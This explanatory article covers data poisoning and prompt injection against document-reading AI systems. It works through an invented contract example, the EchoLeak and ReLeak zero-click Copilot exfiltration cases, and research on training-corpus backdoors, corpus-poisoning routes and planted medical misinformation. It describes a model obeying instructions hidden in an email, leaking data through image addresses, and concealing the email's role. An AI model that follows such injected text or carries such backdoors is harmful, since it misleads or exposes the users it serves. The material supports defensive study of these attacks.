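# Data poisoning and manipulation of AI systems that read documents

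## How AI systems read documents, and how misleading them differs from breaking in

Data poisoning means placing false or crafted material in data that an AI system will learn from or look up, in order to change its output. It is a particular worry for document-reading systems, which take in documents and return a summary, answer, extraction, ranking or judgement. Lawyers use these systems on contracts and court filings, recruiters on CVs, and office workers on their email. They often read only the output, because they use the system to save time. Someone who controls a small part of the incoming text can therefore give them a fluent, plausible but wrong account of it without stealing a password or breaking any software.

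### From the file to the answer

An invented contract illustrates the steps. Harrow Foods buys its packaging from Delmont under a contract it can leave early by giving 90 days' notice and paying a £400,000 fee. Delmont sends the contract as a PDF, and a manager at Harrow wants to know what leaving would cost.

The system first has to get the words out of the file. A PDF exported from a word processor has a text layer, the machine-readable characters that a reader can search and copy. A raw scan is only a picture, so it needs optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn it into text. *OCRia-nano-1* (Markewich and Suo, 2026) describes a fast current parser that takes the text layer first. Its page checks trigger OCR only for scans, image-only regions, and text layers that are invisible or garbled. On mixed pages, the parser masks the text it already has so that the OCR models read only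 what is missing. If a page passes the checks, its characters therefore come straight from the text layer, and the OCR models never compare them with what a person would see.

*OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires every element of OCR output to be verifiable from the image, but real systems fall short of this standard. Many now use vision-language models, which generate the text of a page from its image much as a chatbot writes an answer, and the paper discusses hallucination and omission among the weaknesses of such models. Older pipelines use one component to find the lines of text and another to recognise them, so mistakes in the first step carry into the second. For example, the recogniser never receives a line that the detector misses. Markewich and Suo mention pages in another script which the recogniser for Latin letters turns into "confident-looking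 nonsense". Some newer models can also answer questions directly from the page image, with no separate transcript for anyone to inspect.

A short contract may now go to the language model whole. A large collection will not fit, so the system cuts each document into passages and uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which it first searches a document store and then answers from the passages it found. The search relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text's meaning, and the system computes one for every passage and one for the question. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, q for the question and p for the passage:

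similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The value approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. *ARIAL* (2025) describes such a system for answering questions about scanned documents. It embeds the text segments produced by OCR, picks those with the highest cosine similarity to the question along with keyword matches, and gives them to Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, which writes the answer. If the search finds nothing relevant, the system returns "No answer found". This is a sensible guard against invented answers, but it does not protect against false passages that are relevant to the question. The similarity score measures whether a passage is about exit fees, and a false passage about exit fees can score as high as a true one. To succeed, a poisoned passage has to be retrieved by this search and then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

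In the last step, the software joins the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages or the whole file, and the manager's question into one long text called the prompt. The model continues that text with an answer. The manager reads the answer and decides whether Harrow can afford to leave.

### What the model learned, and where outsiders can write

The model had learned to read contracts long before this one arrived. Its training corpus is a vast collection of text, which software cuts into tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. During training the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more likely. In symbols, for a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ, training lowers the sum

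−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

This expression has no term for truth. A model that has to predict a false sentence does better by learning it, just as it would with a true one. Ordinarily, the model is protected because accurate accounts of a subject tend to outnumber any particular error. Developers then refine the model on much smaller sets of good answers and human preferences.

Outsiders can tamper with the first stage because it requires so much data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers scrape this data from many public sources, and nobody can read it all. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change what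 the pages contain. Dataset publishers can counter this by issuing a cryptographic fingerprint of each page for downloaders to check. A matching fingerprint shows that the page has not changed since the publisher recorded it, but not that its content was trustworthy to begin with.

An outsider's text can enter in three places: the training corpus, the document store, and the file the system is currently reading. Text in the corpus may affect everyone who uses the model, but only after the next round of training. A passage planted in Harrow's document store affects people who search that store, and it can do so the same afternoon. Text inside Delmont's PDF affects whoever gives that PDF to an AI system.

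### The same contract, misread three ways

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might seed the training corpus with pages in which one rare phrase, such as the name of an obscure standard form, always accompanies the claim that exit fees are void. The finished model would read most contracts correctly, but if Harrow's contract contained the phrase, it would answer that leaving costs nothing. Every word in the PDF would be genuine, and a tester who did not know the phrase would probably find nothing wrong with the model either.

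Poisoning the document store requires no trigger. Someone with permission to upload files adds a memo with the false claim that the two companies waived the fee last spring. The search finds the memo because it closely matches the manager's question, and the model reports the waiver, perhaps citing the memo.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model should treat as data, hoping the model will obey them. Here Delmont adds an instruction to the PDF's text layer, invisible on the page, for any AI system to leave the exit fee out of its summary. The manager receives a summary that describes the notice period correctly but omits the £400,000 fee.

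Usage of these terms varies. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks on training data and classify a poisoned document store as indirect prompt injection. That grouping makes sense for sorting attacks by what the attacker controls, but it blurs the difference between false statements and commands, which matters for defence. A perfect filter for commands would catch Delmont's hidden line in the PDF but let the memo through, because its false statement that two companies waived a fee looks like any other sentence in a company's files.

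### Spam filters and search engines

People were feeding misleading text to learning software well before chatbots existed. A Bayesian spam filter uses the words in a message to estimate how likely it is to be spam, and it learns from messages the user has already sorted. At a conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attempts to beat one. In the first, he added random words to a spam message, but only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. In the second, each message carried a remote image that the recipient's mail program would fetch, which told the sender that the message had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this feedback gave him a small set of words that worked. The method was too laborious to be practical, and blocking remote images stopped it. The same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd attacked the training instead, by putting common English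 words into the spam from which a filter learned. Precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another, so more legitimate mail was lost. Lowd and Meek reported in 2005 that retraining the filter defeated the attacks they tried, even when the retraining data contained poison. Retraining such a filter takes little computation because it only updates a table of word counts, but retraining a large language model is very expensive.

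In the 1990s, website owners used a similar trick on search engines. They wrote keywords in white letters on a white background, so the engine's software indexed words that visitors couldn't see. Search companies responded by demoting or removing the sites. Delmont's invisible line also relies on software reading text that people can't see, but while the white text could move a page up the search results, hidden text in a contract can change what a reader is told the contract contains.

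### How this differs from a break-in

An ordinary intruder needs access that the owner never gave, for example through a stolen password or a flaw in a program. Delmont doesn't need such access, because Harrow itself asked for the contract and put it into the system. The same is true of a web page that a crawler collects or a CV that a recruiter invites. The attacker can also exploit the AI system's own access, since an assistant working for an employee can usually open whatever that employee can.

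Misleading a system also does a different kind of harm from breaking in. Security specialists sort harms into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), maps attacks on AI to the same three categories. In a conventional system, integrity usually means that nobody has altered the records. At Harrow, the contract on file can be exactly the one that Delmont sent, while the manager is misled about its terms. Vassilev and colleagues count this as an integrity violation, in which an attacker makes a system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants. They note that researchers have used indirect prompt injection to make systems summarise sources incorrectly and hide some sources. An attack can also leak secrets, but that takes extra steps that the false reading does not require.

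A break-in often leaves marks that security teams know to look for, such as failed logins, unfamiliar programs or connections to odd addresses. Harrow's logs would show only normal events, with a supplier sending a file, a manager asking a question and the system answering. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C advises keeping the model's full input and output and its calls to other software, because attackers will probably need several tries and failed calls may reveal them early. This is good advice for an assistant that can act, but it helps less with one that only summarises, because leaving an exit fee out of a summary produces no failed call. To find the omission, somebody would have to compare the summary with the contract, which is the work Harrow bought the system to avoid. The stored input would at least let an investigator reconstruct the mistake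 later.

How long the effect lasts depends on where the attacker put the text. An injected line works for as long as people give that file to a susceptible system. A false memo stays in a RAG system's document store until someone deletes it, which ends the effect at once because the system's knowledge can change without retraining. Backdoors are harder to remove. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. An attack can also persist in the notes that some assistants keep between conversations. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, from August 2026, describes a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis found in Microsoft's assistant, including persistent memory poisoning. Microsoft has since patched it.

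Vendors can patch particular routes of attack, as Microsoft did in that case, but no update will enable a model to detect that a well-written memo in its own company's files is deliberately false. Whether updates can stop injected commands is more debatable, and the best-known argument on that question comes from a British government agency.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's case against the SQL comparison

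In a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues against the habit among security professionals of treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor can type SQL into a form and have the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

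Prompt injection looks like SQL injection because instructions and data travel together in both, and Vassilev and colleagues had called it "a similar flaw" some months before David C's post. David C agrees that the two look alike but argues that the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so there is a boundary to enforce, whereas a language model processes all of its input the same way, to predict the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, mark which part of the prompt is data, or run a detector over incoming text, but the model's underlying mechanism still does not separate instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

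David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for them. The practical advice assumes that the trick will sometimes work. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, so a model reading email from strangers should have no access to powerful tools. Ordinary code with fixed rules should limit what the system can do. Lists of forbidden phrases are a poor defence because an attacker can reword a command endlessly, and buyers should be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection outright. Where the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. The history of SQL injection helps explain the urgency. It peaked around 2010, when a great many websites already relied on databases,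 and it took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults.

This argument is based on how models work and includes no measurements, and its wording is careful, since "may never" is weaker than "cannot". Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, agrees about the cause but is more hopeful about a fix. Interviewed for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), he pointed to research on models that better distinguish instructions from data. David C seems right about what a cautious buyer should assume in the meantime, but lowering privileges protects some systems better than others. It keeps a misled model from sending files or moving money. A summariser with no tools can still leave out Harrow's exit fee, and a person whose privileges nobody has reduced can then do the damage by acting on the summary.

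### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the flaw Gruss was discussing, lies on the border between a misreading and a break-in. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs and can search a user's email and files. Gruss and colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned and found the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who can only send an employee an email, with no account, no inside access and no way to put a question to Copilot.

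That email reads like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for the assistant. They take effect only when the employee asks Copilot about an internal matter and its search retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. The model then follows the instructions and places confidential details inside the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program fetches the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee opens no attachment and follows no link. It got past Microsoft's detector for injected prompts, its filter on outgoing links and its list of permitted web domains. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of the attack's source. Graham-Cumming's spam had also reported back through a remote image in 2004.

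Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Aim Security published on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a flaw and attributed part of the delay to its novelty. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence that anyone used the attack. When they call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, "real-world" refers to the product, since there was no known theft. The claim to be first also needs qualifying, because *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's advance was that it didn't require the victim to click a link, as those attacks did.

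Willison also names the conditions that turn a misreading into a leak: the system has access to private data, it takes in text from an attacker, and it can send data out. Without a way to send data out, EchoLeak would have leaked nothing, but the model would still have followed a stranger's email and could have given the employee a false answer because of it. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. A version that only falsified answers would very likely have scored far lower, and might not have received a record.

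Microsoft's repair did not end this type of attack. On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, a set of three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, each starting from an email that the victim need not open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address in one case, a link to a saved file in another, and code in the third, where a documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no use against real victims. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, notes that the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year before, and quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made".

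## How many poisoned documents it takes: the 250-document experiment

Of the three places where an outsider's text can enter an AI system, the training corpus looks the hardest to influence, because a few pages make up so little of it. Earlier research on poisoning a corpus usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as the 0.1 per cent in a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. Developers train larger models on more data, so the same percentage means more poisoned text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, large models would be harder to poison than small ones.

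*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the assumption. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training corpora. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested.

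### Seventy-two models

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio of data to model size for a given computing budget. To see whether the amount of clean text mattered on its own, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each of the eight resulting combinations of model and corpus, the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

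Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because the model becomes useless whenever the phrase appears. The team chose it because its effect can be detected during the first stage of training. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be detected at that stage, because the model has not yet been trained to refuse them.

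The measure of success was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. It takes the sum that training tries to lower, averages it over the n tokens of the text, and applies the exponential function:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 20 equally likely options. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. The team gave the models 300 openings from texts held out of training, had them continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text had noticeably degraded.

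### What 250 documents did

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in small and large models, after they had processed about the same number of poisoned documents. This was especially true in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Divided by the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on, this is about 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent. The same calculation for the other sizes shows how far the older assumption overstated the attacker's task:

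| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1 per cent | Share filled by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035 per cent |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.0011 per cent |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003 per cent |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016 per cent |

One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset any dilution by the extra clean text. Dilution seems to have been weak anyway, since halving or doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size made little difference.

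"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment does not give a precise number. The team tested only three counts, so the threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 and could change within that range as models grow. The largest model also had only a fortieth of the 520 billion parameters in the NIST example. The finding applies only to triggered behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's loss of quality on clean text does depend on the share of poisoned data, roughly as a power law.

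### A change of language, and poisoned fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, a less crude target than gibberish. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its original training and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. In the poisoned samples, a German translation replaced the English after the trigger. The share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many the model had processed. Each poisoned sample was less effective when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because the model needs several separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In a related run, the poisoned model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would not have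 noticed the backdoor.

Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the language switch. The speed of the decline varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned text, but the team compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers refine a model on a smaller set of examples. Here the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The formula that best fitted the results, for k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, was

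success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^k))

For a success rate of 80 per cent, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas might also fit, so the exact numbers matter less than how little they change. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch language more than 80 per cent of the time, across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The order of the examples mattered much more than the size of the dataset. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

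In some set-ups, clean data helps the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on them had no visible effect. After the team added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and in English otherwise.

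Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists supply. When every example contains both the number task and the name, training tends to link the hidden trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task lack the trait, so training links it to the name instead. The same pattern appeared with antiquated bird names and with an image classifier, so it does not depend on the strange way the number lists carry German. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not produce the effect on its own. A suspicious batch of data can therefore look harmless when tested alone and still plant a backdoor when added to a larger dataset.

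### Getting text into a corpus

In all these experiments, the researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves. An outsider would need a way to get poisoned data into the training set, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two such methods.

Their first method was to buy lapsed domains that appear in datasets made up only of web addresses. The team calculated that an attacker could control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for no more than $60 a year. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, the team bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. It counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none.

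The other method relied on timing. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep whatever text an article contained when it was copied. The copying ran in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. They used the time editors had taken to undo past edits to estimate that well-timed changes could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The team made no edits, and it expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

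Some of this has since become harder. Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic fingerprints, and the most popular download tool can check them. But a fingerprint also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators corrected it. The team estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

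### Comment sections and rewritten text

Wikipedia is also a very small part of a modern corpus, with 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open one. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many corpora. They then simulated the rest of the journey without posting anything on live sites. Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance that a comment on a random page reaches the corpus is the product of the three:

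0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus, which automated commenting software could do. Those comments might not reproduce the 250-document result, however, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the earlier experiment ran to 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish.

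Gibberish may also fail to survive a newer step in preparing data, in which a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, only 1.2 per cent of the gibberish poison survived, but 65.3 per cent of the documents with a fluent false preference, such as a claim that one carmaker is better than another, still contained it. Rewriting therefore removes gibberish, which Souly and colleagues used in their main experiment, much more effectively than it removes false claims that could mislead a reader.

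### From gibberish to a believable misreading

Someone who asks for a contract summary and gets gibberish or German knows at once that something is wrong. The backdoor imagined for Harrow's contract, in which a rare phrase makes the model report that exit fees are void, would have to produce a fluent answer that fits the rest of the document. Nobody has shown that 250 documents can create such a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Poisoned documents that repeat a false claim, such as a medical one, are a different case because they need no trigger.

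The planted preferences come closer to a believable misreading. Graf and colleagues trained small models on a corpus in which 0.1 per cent of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, then measured how often each model found the favourable statement more likely. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this rose from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After ordinary fine-tuning, that model was only 2.6 percentage points above a clean one, while the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect.

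Models go through further training before people use them, so this loss matters as much as the number of documents. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an attack's efficiency, or how much data the attacker must poison for a given effect, from its persistence, or how well the effect survives later training and other new conditions. The 250-document result concerns efficiency, and Souly and colleagues ran only a limited test of persistence. They trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in an imitation of safety training, including German questions with English answers, and the language switch almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30 per cent. But this training directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know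 what an attacker has planted cannot target it so precisely.

### A backdoor that survived later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested persistence more fully in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 per cent was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer, in three further stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

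The form of the poison made a large difference. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, while others stated in ordinary prose, for instance in a technical note, that the trigger calls for the command. With a trigger that could occur naturally, a file path containing a company's name, the prose version succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model after all three stages, compared with 3.2 per cent for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean training overwrites a learned response more easily than a learned fact. The prose version is also harder to filter out of a corpus, because a false statement in a technical note is much harder to spot than a staged conversation.

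The 92.7 per cent figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 tries. The rate per try was 50.9 per cent. The higher rate is relevant because an attacker who can wait for many users may need only one success, but a single user would face the per-try rate. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates fell to 10.5 per cent over 32 tries and 1.8 per cent per try.

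Larger models kept the backdoor better. With the file-path trigger, success over 32 tries rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent in the larger ones. Graf and colleagues, however, had found that planted preferences faded more in larger models. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the wording of the poison and the later training, so it is hard to say which trend would hold for a misread document. The command was also a fixed string, whereas a misreading would have to vary with the text.

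Hu and colleagues say the 250-document experiment showed that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues, who ran it, say they did not demonstrate this. Hu and colleagues' own low-dose test suggests that survival is much harder with so little poisoned text. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the corpus, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts over 32 tries, against 20 per cent for a comparable run at the full dose. This was a single run, and another with more poison scored only 0.8 per cent, so the exact figure means little. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably planted a gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model.

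## Medical falsehoods planted in a training corpus

Unlike a backdoor, a false medical claim needs no trigger. If enough pages in a corpus falsely link a vaccine to some illness, a model trained on them can repeat the claim when asked an ordinary question about the vaccine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how little false text this takes.

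An attack without a trigger is less reliable, but the falsehood can reach anyone who asks about the subject. When the trigger is a rare phrase, the model learns what follows it only from the poisoned documents, so it nearly always produces the output the attacker wants. False pages about vaccines compete with many accurate ones, so the model repeats the falsehood only some of the time.

### The open parts of The Pile

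The team simulated its attack on The Pile, a public training corpus that combines 22 collections of text. The researchers considered whether outsiders could add false material to each collection if somebody compiled it again today. In their paper's supplement, they class seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles, because nobody rigorously checks what users post there. They class the other 15 as stable, including the research papers in PubMed, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, and Wikipedia, because its editors are vigilant. They accept, however, that the well-timed Wikipedia edits Carlini and colleagues described could still get through.

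PubMed supplies most of the medical terms in The Pile. But about 27.4 per cent come from unmoderated web sources, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

The researchers chose 20 concepts each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile mentions these 60 concepts more than 14 million times, in about 4.5 per cent of its documents. GPT-3.5 then wrote 50,000 false articles for each field, 5,000 per attacked concept, which implies ten attacked concepts per field. The rest served as controls. The model's safeguards did little to prevent this, and the team suspects that they rely too much on alarming vocabulary, which a calm article recommending the wrong treatment does not contain.

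One of the fake studies claimed that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia. NYU Langone, where the researchers work, explains that an attacker could hide such an article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a crawler might collect it. Some systems also search the web as they answer, which matters in the next section's case of an invented disease.

### From 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent

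The first seven models each had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean data, and for the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training tokens. One per cent is about 314 million tokens, but the 50,000 articles on a field contained only about 30 million, so the models at that level must have been trained on each article around ten times. The poisoned models produced more misinformation about the attacked concepts and, according to TechSpot, more harmful text on other medical subjects too. The team trained all the poisoned models itself, although NYU Langone's summary gives GPT-4 and Llama 2 as the targets.

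To find the smallest amount of misinformation that would have an effect, the researchers tested vaccine misinformation and also trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their main finding that replacing one million of the 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content". The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, about 1,500 pages in total, which cost US$5 to generate.

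The rise in that sentence could be relative or in percentage points, but percentage points are much more likely. TechSpot reports that just over 7 per cent of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. If the rate of harmful passages was similar, a relative rise of 4.8 per cent would be only about a third of a percentage point. The team would have needed around 30,000 passages from each model to show that such a small difference was not due to chance, and it reviewed hundreds. A rise of 4.8 points would show up in a sample of that size. Such a rise means roughly five more harmful passages in every hundred, which is serious in medicine but much less severe than Tangermann's description of a model that "falls apart".

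The researchers produced the passages by giving each model the start of a sentence, such as the name of a concept followed by "treatment", and having it write at least 30 more tokens. Clinicians then judged each passage's potential for harm without knowing which model had written it. The choice of openings probably affected the result. Six of the ten vaccine openings concerned risks, side effects, dangers or safety, so the measured rate applies best to people who are already worried. The models also had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

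The team estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They multiplied the 2,000 articles by 20 because the corpus is 20 times as large. Souly and colleagues found that triggered backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, regardless of the size of the corpus. If that were also true here, the attack would need far fewer than 40,000 articles, but it may not be true of a falsehood that accurate pages in the corpus contradict.

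### Why the exam scores stayed the same

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. All five are multiple choice. The researchers had each model assign a probability to every option, averaged the results over different orders of the options, and took the most probable option as the model's answer. The tests therefore measured how well the models chose among given answers, while the clinicians had judged text the models wrote themselves.

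The tests also cover far more medicine than the attack did. Suppose that 25 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set were about vaccines and that the poison changed one answer in 20. The model would lose about one question, or 0.1 of a percentage point. For a model that scores around 50 per cent, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,273) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

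so the loss would disappear in the noise.

A much stronger attack also left scores looking normal. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to real patient notes that discouraged vaccination. Afterwards it recommended vaccines in 20.4 per cent of cases, compared with 99.5 per cent for a copy fine-tuned on clean answers. It scored 78.9 per cent on MedQA, against the clean copy's 81.9, and 69.9 per cent on MedMCQA, a test from Indian medical entrance exams, against 73.6. The researchers describe the scores as at the same level, but the MedMCQA gap is larger than chance would easily explain, since each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. However, a hospital that buys a model has no clean copy to compare it with, and 69.9 per cent on its own would not look suspicious.

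In these experiments, GPT-4o resisted the attack no better than the older GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama 2 models. The attack did require control over a large part of the fine-tuning data, which is much harder to get than a place in a web crawl. The weights that fine-tuning added to Llama-3.3 also grew larger as the share of poisoned data rose. Shrinking the largest of these weights cut the attack's success at provoking unnecessary X-rays from 100 to 72 per cent but helped less with other tasks, so this pattern is at best a first step towards detecting such attacks.

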